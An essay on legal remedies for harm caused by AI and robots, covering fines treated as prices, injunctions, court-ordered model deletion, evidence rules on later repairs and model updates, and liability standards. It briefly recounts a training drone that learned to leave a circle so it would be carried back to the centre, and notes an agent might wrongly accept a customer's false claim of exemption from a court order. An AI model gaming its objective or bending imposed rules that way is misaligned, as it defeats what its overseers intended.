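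In *Remedies for Robots*, Lemley and Casey (2019) examine what courts can usefully order when a robot, which for them includes software such as parole algorithms, causes harm. They divide remedies into compensation, which aims to put the injured person where she would have been without the wrong, and prevention, which aims to discourage, stop or undo harm. Compensation is easier to apply to AI than prevention, which has to change what a machine does. A child's liver damage, for example, costs the same to treat whether a pharmacist or an AI agent gave the wrong dose.

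### When a fine is a price

A driver can see the fine for running a red light as punishment for doing something forbidden, or as the price of not waiting. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes used the term "bad man" for someone who sees all law in the second way and cares only about the material consequences. Most people mix the two views, but Lemley and Casey argue that programmers have to choose, because they must give the software either an absolute rule against entering on red or a number for how bad doing so would be.

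Suppose a parcel company's self-driving vans choose their speed by minimising cost. Speeding saves $3 on an ordinary trip, and the police catch one speeding trip in a hundred. A $200 fine costs an average of $2 a trip, so the vans speed. A $400 fine costs $4 a trip, so they stop. Some trips are more urgent, though, and if a van is carrying blood to a hospital, speeding might be worth $50:

| Fine | Average cost per speeding trip | Ordinary trip | Urgent trip |
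|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $2 | Speeds | Speeds |
| $400 | $4 | Keeps to the limit | Speeds |
| $6,000 | $60 | Keeps to the limit | Keeps to the limit |

The $400 fine works rather well because it stops ordinary speeding but still lets the blood arrive quickly. An absolute rule would have the same effect as the $6,000 fine. As with the freight agent, the fine works only if the vans take it into account. Vans that minimised only journey time would speed however large the fine was.

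A legislature has to decide what is wrong with speeding before it can set the fine. Suppose speeding causes an average of $1.50 of harm per trip. If speeding is acceptable as long as the company covers the harm, the fine should be $150, and the company should pay it and let its vans keep speeding. If speeding is forbidden, the fine must be more than $300 to deter it even on ordinary trips. People who argue about the size of a penalty may therefore be disagreeing about the standard.

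Peter Asaro, whom Lemley and Casey quote, argues that punishing a machine and fixing it are "essentially the same", since both change how it values outcomes. This is nearly right for the vans' speed. Raising the fine to $400 has the same effect as telling the software to treat speeding as a $4 loss. But the company can change the software privately, whereas it pays the fine only after somebody finds that a van broke the limit.

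How a company responds to a price can also affect whether people think it did wrong. Suppose a van hits a pedestrian, whose lawyer finds the line of code that weighs the fine for speeding against the time saved. Lemley and Casey observe that juries punish companies for writing down such calculations, although economists want companies to make them. If designers then add the likely punishment to the calculation, the price exceeds the harm and the vans become too cautious. Lemley and Casey would therefore restrict what juries can award in some cases. But the jury may reasonably be angry because it thinks the company was never entitled to treat the speed limit as a price.

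In general, Lemley and Casey want the law to focus less on moral fault and more on making robots, or the companies behind them, bear the costs they cause. This would probably compensate more victims, but it would also let a company pay everything it owes without ever explaining its conduct.

### Turning a court order into behaviour

To forbid something outright, a court can issue an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. Lemley and Casey initially find injunctions promising for machines because software will reliably follow a rule in its code, while employees may ignore an order.

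However, the defendant who has to write that code may be the machine's owner, who often has neither the skill nor the legal right to change the machine and can only ask the supplier for help or stop using it. American courts also cannot simply order a defendant to obey the law. They have to describe the required conduct in reasonable detail. An order might require a car to stop whenever the chance of a pedestrian stepping into its path exceeds 0.2 per cent, but it is hard to see how a judge would choose that number.

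A precise rule also leaves out the exceptions that people take for granted. Every driver knows they may cross a double yellow line to avoid a child who runs into the road, and no sensible police officer would ticket them for it. A programmer has to write that exception into the rule and decide whether it also covers animals such as deer and squirrels.

If a system learned its behaviour from data, there may be no line of code to change. A court might order a company to stop its parole software from considering race, but the software could reach much the same results by using the street where a prisoner grew up. The experiments on unlearning suggest that even the developer might have trouble telling whether the information was gone.

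Changing one behaviour can also affect others. Men reoffend more often than women, so software that ignores sex will overestimate the risk that women pose. A car with an absolute rule against hitting pedestrians might avoid city streets and add to the traffic on motorways. Lemley and Casey also describe a drone that engineers were training to fly towards the centre of a circle. Whenever it left the circle, they switched it off and carried it back inside. The drone learned to fly out when it was near the edge, because that was the quickest way to the middle.

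Lemley and Casey therefore advise courts to order a result, let the company work out how to achieve it, and allow time for testing. The Munich court similarly forbade Google to repeat certain statements but did not tell it how to change its system. Waiting for tests is harder to justify while children are getting the wrong dose, but a court could order a pharmacy chain to stop giving children's doses until its new version is ready.

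Some of these difficulties have eased since 2019, because current models can follow instructions in ordinary language. A pharmacy chain could paste a court's order into its agent's instructions the day it was issued. Suppose the order forbids the agent to give a child's dose until the parent has read out the strength on the label. A father writes that his daughter has just drunk half a bottle of paracetamol and asks how much is dangerous. If a filter blocked every answer containing a dose, he might get no answer. A language model can probably tell that the order concerned giving medicine, and direct him to emergency services at once.

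A model that can recognise exceptions to a court order may also make exceptions where none exist. For example, it may accept a customer's false claim that the order doesn't apply to him. The model's discretion allows the company to apply the order more sensibly, but with less of the certainty that first attracted Lemley and Casey to injunctions. The company will often need a coded limit as well, at least for the most dangerous mistakes.

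An order also changes how a court judges the next failure. Before the order, a court would have asked whether the chain took reasonable care. Afterwards, it can ask whether the agent broke the order by giving a dose without checking the strength. A chain that tested its agent thoroughly may have taken reasonable care and still have broken the order through a single lapse, although a court might well be lenient.

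### Deleting a model that works

A company may have to delete a model even if nothing is wrong with how it behaves. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, settled a case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The agency alleged that the company had misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed using its users' pictures. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to similar terms over an app that had collected children's data without proper parental consent. It had to destroy any algorithms derived from that data and pay $1.5 million.

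The accuracy of these models made no difference. If the companies had deleted only the data, they would have kept much of what they gained by taking it. Lemley and Casey describe remedies with a similar purpose in other areas of law, such as making someone who copies a trade secret hand over the profits. These remedies aim to leave the wrongdoer no better off than if it had obeyed the law. Retraining such a model to behave better would not achieve that, because the company would still have a product built on data it should not have used.

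How much a company must delete therefore depends on which of its acts was unlawful. In 2025 a federal judge in California held that Anthropic's use of books to train Claude was lawful, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Under the $1.5 billion settlement that followed, Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files but did not have to destroy its models.

Lemley and Casey call the permanent shutdown of a system the "robot death penalty" and think courts should use it rarely, because it destroys the good parts of a system along with the bad. The loss may be modest for a small facial recognition model. But if a general-purpose model took months to train, deleting it because of a few thousand photographs would be a very heavy penalty, and a court might prefer to make the company pay for the photographs. A rich company could then treat the payment as the price of taking data,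 much as the parcel company treats its fines.

### When the fix defines the fault

A repair can also be evidence that something was wrong. The Supreme Court of California considered a dispute over such evidence in *Ault v. International Harvester Co* (1974). In November 1964 Darrell Ault was a passenger in a Scout, an off-road vehicle, when it plunged 500 feet from a canyon road while travelling at 10 to 15 miles an hour. Neither he nor the driver could remember what had happened. Ault's experts said the gear box's aluminium alloy had failed from metal fatigue and sent the vehicle out of control, while the manufacturer said the gear box had broken in the fall. In 1967 the manufacturer began making the gear box from malleable iron, which is stronger. The jury heard about the change and awarded Ault $700,000.

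The iron gear box mattered because people usually judge a design by comparing it with another. Under the American Law Institute's influential 1998 summary of product law, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced its foreseeable risks and leaving that alternative out made the product not reasonably safe. States vary in how closely they follow this, but an injured person generally has a stronger case if she can point to a better design. The manufacturer's own next version is an obvious candidate because it exists, it works, and the manufacturer evidently thought it was worth the money.

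The comparison is even easier with an AI model, if someone has kept the old version. An expert can put the mother's question about paracetamol to the January agent and the June agent a thousand times each, whereas nobody can send the same Scout down the same road with an iron gear box.

Whether the June agent's success counts against the January one depends on what the developer changed. If it added a line telling the agent to ask about the bottle, anyone could have written that line in January. If it used a training method that researchers discovered in May, the improvement is evidence of progress but little evidence of how careful the developer was in January. Many updates will combine both kinds of change, and an expert could separate their effects by adding only the new line to the January agent and rerunning the test.

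### Keeping the fix from the jury

In American federal courts, an injured person cannot use a repair made after the injury to prove negligence, other blameworthy conduct, a defect, or the need for a warning. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence applies this limit to any later measure that would have made the injury less likely.

The committee that drafted the rule gave two reasons. The first is that a repair is not an admission of fault, since a careful company may have an accident and learn from it, or may add a guard because a customer was careless. The committee quoted a nineteenth-century English judge, Baron Bramwell, who rejected the idea that because "the world gets wiser as it gets older" it must have been foolish before. The second reason, which the committee found more persuasive, is that companies might put off repairs if lawyers could use them in court. *The Proposed Amendment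 to Federal Rule of Evidence 407* (Richardson, 1996) describes the same reasoning in an 1892 Supreme Court case about a worker injured by a falling pulley. The court held that taking precautions against the future does not admit responsibility for the past.

The rule allows evidence of a repair for other purposes. If a company denies that a safer design was feasible, the injured person can use the company's later design to contradict it. In a case against Boeing over a crash, the court allowed evidence of a redesigned alternator shaft for this purpose. A repair can also show who was in control, as when a road contractor put up warning signs after an accident, showing that it controlled that stretch of road.

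A company can prevent the first of these uses by not disputing the point. The pharmacy chain could concede that its agent was able to ask about the bottle, and argue only that the chain acted reasonably in not making it ask. The mother would then have to make her case without the chain's update. Her expert could still add a line to the January agent and show the jury that it worked, because the expert would have made that change.

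Whether a jury can hear about a later repair also depends on who made it and why. *A Proposal to Amend Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence* describes a worker who sued a tractor manufacturer over the design of its cab. The jury could hear that his employer had modified the cab after the accident, because the employer was not part of the lawsuit and the evidence would not discourage it from making repairs. Likewise, if the mother sued only the developer, she could probably tell the jury that the pharmacy chain had since introduced human checks.

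Courts have also allowed evidence of changes that a government required, reasoning that excluding it would not encourage voluntary repairs. So a jury might hear about retraining that a regulator ordered, and count it against the developer, but not hear about the same retraining if the developer had chosen to do it. This gives developers a reason to act before a regulator makes them.

California's highest court disagreed in Ault's case, holding that the state's version of the rule applies to negligence and not to strict liability. The judges thought it unrealistic that a company selling tens of thousands of vehicles would leave a dangerous part in place, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep evidence out of one trial. According to *§ 13.07 Strict Liability Cases*, many states have followed this reasoning, though critics reply that a single lawsuit can threaten a small manufacturer's survival.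 In 1997, however, an amendment extended the federal rule to product defects.

The Californian argument fits a large AI developer quite well. A company with millions of users has strong reasons to correct a dangerous model whatever the rules of evidence are. The boiler firm might have only a handful of customers and worry more about the daughter's lawsuit than about a future one from the next tenant. But William Clark, one of the judges in Ault's case, raised an objection in his dissent that has become more relevant. He wrote that car makers alter hundreds of things in each year's model, and that it would be absurd to treat every alteration as an admission that the old car was defective.

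### What jurors make of a repair

Chao and Santos (2019), in *How Evidence of Subsequent Remedial Measures Matters*, tested how verdicts are affected by evidence that a defendant made something safer after an injury. More than 1,700 mock jurors watched videos in which both sides argued a case and a judge gave instructions. In one case, a woman had fallen down a steep staircase and the owner later added a landing. In the other, a snowboarder sued a manufacturer that had later made a safer design. Only some jurors heard about the later change, and some of them were also told to use it only for a limited purpose, with or without an explanation of why.

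In both cases, the injured person won significantly more often when jurors knew about the change, and the effect was larger in the staircase case. Only stating the limit made no significant difference in either case. Explaining the limit reduced the effect in the staircase case but did not eliminate it, and made no significant difference in the snowboard case. So once jurors have heard about a repair, a judge cannot rely on an instruction to make them disregard it.

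The snowboard jurors who knew about the safer design also awarded less money, after reductions for the snowboarder's own share of the blame. Lower awards can offset a higher chance of winning. If evidence of a repair raised the chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent but lowered the average award from $120,000 to $100,000, the claim would be worth $60,000 on average either way. These figures are invented, but Chao and Santos likewise found no significant difference in the average value of the snowboard claim.

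The Civil Jury Project's *Rethinking Evidence of Subsequent Remedial Measures* suggests that jurors may have thought better of a company that had improved its product. It does not establish the cause, and the staircase case showed no significant effect on damages. The paper still suggests, as a tactic, that a defendant who is likely to lose anyway may want to tell the jury about the repair.

If the suspicion is right, jurors took the redesign both as a sign that the old snowboard was unsafe and as a reason to be lenient with the company. Leniency would make sense if they were deciding on a punishment. But compensation is supposed to cover the snowboarder's losses, such as his medical bills, and the redesign did not reduce those.

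### A model that changes every few weeks

Frequent updates make it harder to say which changes came after an injury and which came before. Suppose a developer releases a medicine agent on 1 March. On 20 March it gives Amir's parents the wrong dose. On 2 April the developer releases a version that asks about the bottle. On 10 April a pharmacy that is still using the first version gives Beth's parents the wrong dose too. If both families sue the developer, the April update has a different status in each case:

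| Where they sue | Amir, injured before the update | Beth, injured after the update |
|---|---|---|
| US federal court | The family cannot use the update to prove fault or a defect, but may use it for other purposes | Rule 407 does not exclude it |
| California state court, strict liability | The rule on later repairs does not exclude it | The rule does not exclude it |
| Court applying the EU directive | The update alone does not make the first version defective | The update alone does not make the first version defective |

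The federal rule does not protect the developer against Beth's family because the 1997 amendment limited it to changes made after the injury. Minnesota's courts take the same approach to design changes made between a purchase and an accident, according to notes published by the Minnesota Legislature. A judge could still exclude evidence of the update if it was irrelevant or likely to mislead the jury.

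Beth's case is also stronger because by 10 April the developer knew about the danger and had a working fix, so it needed a good explanation for leaving the old version in use. It may have one, since some customers stay on one version because they have tested it and are afraid that an update will break something else. But the developer could have warned them, or switched off children's doses in the old version.

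A fix usually raises the standard for later injuries because it makes the risk known and the precaution cheap. The effect is stronger for software because updates are easy to distribute. Lemley and Casey note that a court can order a company to update machines that customers already own, which is rarely possible with ordinary products. A company that can quickly correct every copy has less excuse for leaving some dangerous.

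For earlier injuries, under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a product is not defective solely because a better one exists, a rule that explicitly covers updates. Courts must still take account of recalls and other safety measures, but these do not by themselves create a presumption that the product was defective. A court could therefore consider the April update alongside the developer's test results and complaints from parents, and decide how much weight to give it.

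Federal courts in the United States also disagree about whether a routine update must be connected with the injury to be excluded from evidence. McQuillan (2022), in *Limiting Limited Liability*, contrasts two cases. In one, a woman lost most of a toe after using a cooling device continuously following surgery, and the manufacturer later added a warning against this to its label. The appeal court excluded the new label without asking why the manufacturer had changed it. In the other, a man sued over a hernia implant. The judge required a causal link between the injury and the later change, because otherwise even something the company did ten years afterwards might be excluded.

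An update to an AI model may alter its behaviour in thousands of situations, and almost any general improvement could have made some earlier injury less likely. If the reason for a change doesn't matter, a developer might exclude most of its later history. Requiring a link means the developer has to show that it made the change because of what happened to Amir, which would be awkward for a company whose release notes mentioned only "improvements to medicine advice". McQuillan prefers to require the link, which also encourages companies to be open about why they changed something.

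Other rules encourage developers to say less. *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures; Notification of Defect*, in the Texas Rules of Evidence, lets an injured person use a manufacturer's written notice to a purchaser about a defect as proof of that defect. A developer that frankly warned its customers in writing might therefore be worse off in a Texas court than one that quietly released an update. It would be a pity if lawyers advised against such warnings, because a pharmacy needs to know that last month's advice may have been wrong. The warning might also protect the developer from a claim by Beth's family.

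### What it did and what it has become

Developers may feel it is unfair to judge them by a model they no longer use, and for some decisions they are right. A court deciding whether to forbid future conduct should look at how the system behaves now and how likely the fault is to return. If the new agent reliably asks about the bottle, an order to withdraw it would only deprive parents of useful advice.

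Correcting a system later may affect the remedy, but it doesn't change who was at fault. A driver who takes lessons after a crash may deserve to get her licence back sooner, but the lessons don't change how well she drove on the day. To decide whether the pharmacy agent's advice to Amir's parents was defective, a court needs the version they used and the information available at the time. Demonstrating the current agent in court would be almost irrelevant. It could also hurt the developer's case, because if one of its witnesses claimed that the March version was as safe as possible, the family could use the April version to challenge the claim.

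The launch date may not be the right date for judging an AI system's design. Courts usually judge the design of a product such as a lawnmower as it was when it left the manufacturer's hands, but a developer that runs a model on its own servers keeps control of it after launch. The EU directive allows for this by judging a product as of the moment the manufacturer gave up control, if that came after the product went on the market. This makes it difficult for such a developer to argue that a design was good enough in December because it was good enough in March.

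Lemley and Casey would go further and make improvement part of the standard. They think negligence law gives people little reason to get better, because it compares them with other people, who change slowly. It can even become more lenient if a dangerous habit such as texting while driving becomes common enough for juries to see it as normal. For robots, they suggest a test of "robotic reasonableness" that compares each system with others of its type. The law could protect systems that are much safer than average and hold those that lag behind liable, or even shut down the worst 10 per cent every year.

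A test that shut down the worst 10 per cent of AI systems would make one developer's fix a problem for its rivals, which could be a powerful incentive to improve. But there will always be a worst 10 per cent, however safe or dangerous the systems are. If ten medicine agents each made fewer than one serious error in ten million answers, shutting down the least accurate would protect hardly anyone. If all ten were dangerous, nine dangerous agents would remain in use.

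### Whatever retraining can achieve

If each successful correction shows what was possible, the standard for an AI system might simply be the best behaviour that retraining can produce. This standard has some merit, because it seems unfair to blame a developer for failing to do the impossible, and comparing a system with an achievable alternative is more informative than demanding perfection.

But retraining can sometimes reduce errors further than a developer is obliged to. Suppose the improved pharmacy agent makes 2.5 serious errors per million answers, and further training would reduce this to two at a cost of 50p per question. If each error causes a loss of £200,000, the extra training would prevent only 10p of harm per question, so a developer that spent the money elsewhere would not have been careless.

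Retraining can also achieve too little. An agent that advises people on insulin might make a serious error once in every thousand answers, however its developer trains it, while pharmacists make one in a hundred thousand. If we judged the agent only by what retraining can achieve, we would find no fault with it, yet at a thousand questions a day it would endanger somebody's life about once a day. The pharmacy chain could have chosen not to use the agent, even though the developer could not have improved it.

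Another difficulty arises if only the developer knows what retraining can do. A company that spent little on research, or never looked for errors with insulin, could honestly report that it had no better method. Its lack of effort would then lower the standard it had to meet. A forum can avoid this by basing the standard on what a patient is entitled to expect of anyone who advises on insulin. If no amount of training can get an agent to meet that standard, the chain can have a pharmacist answer the question.
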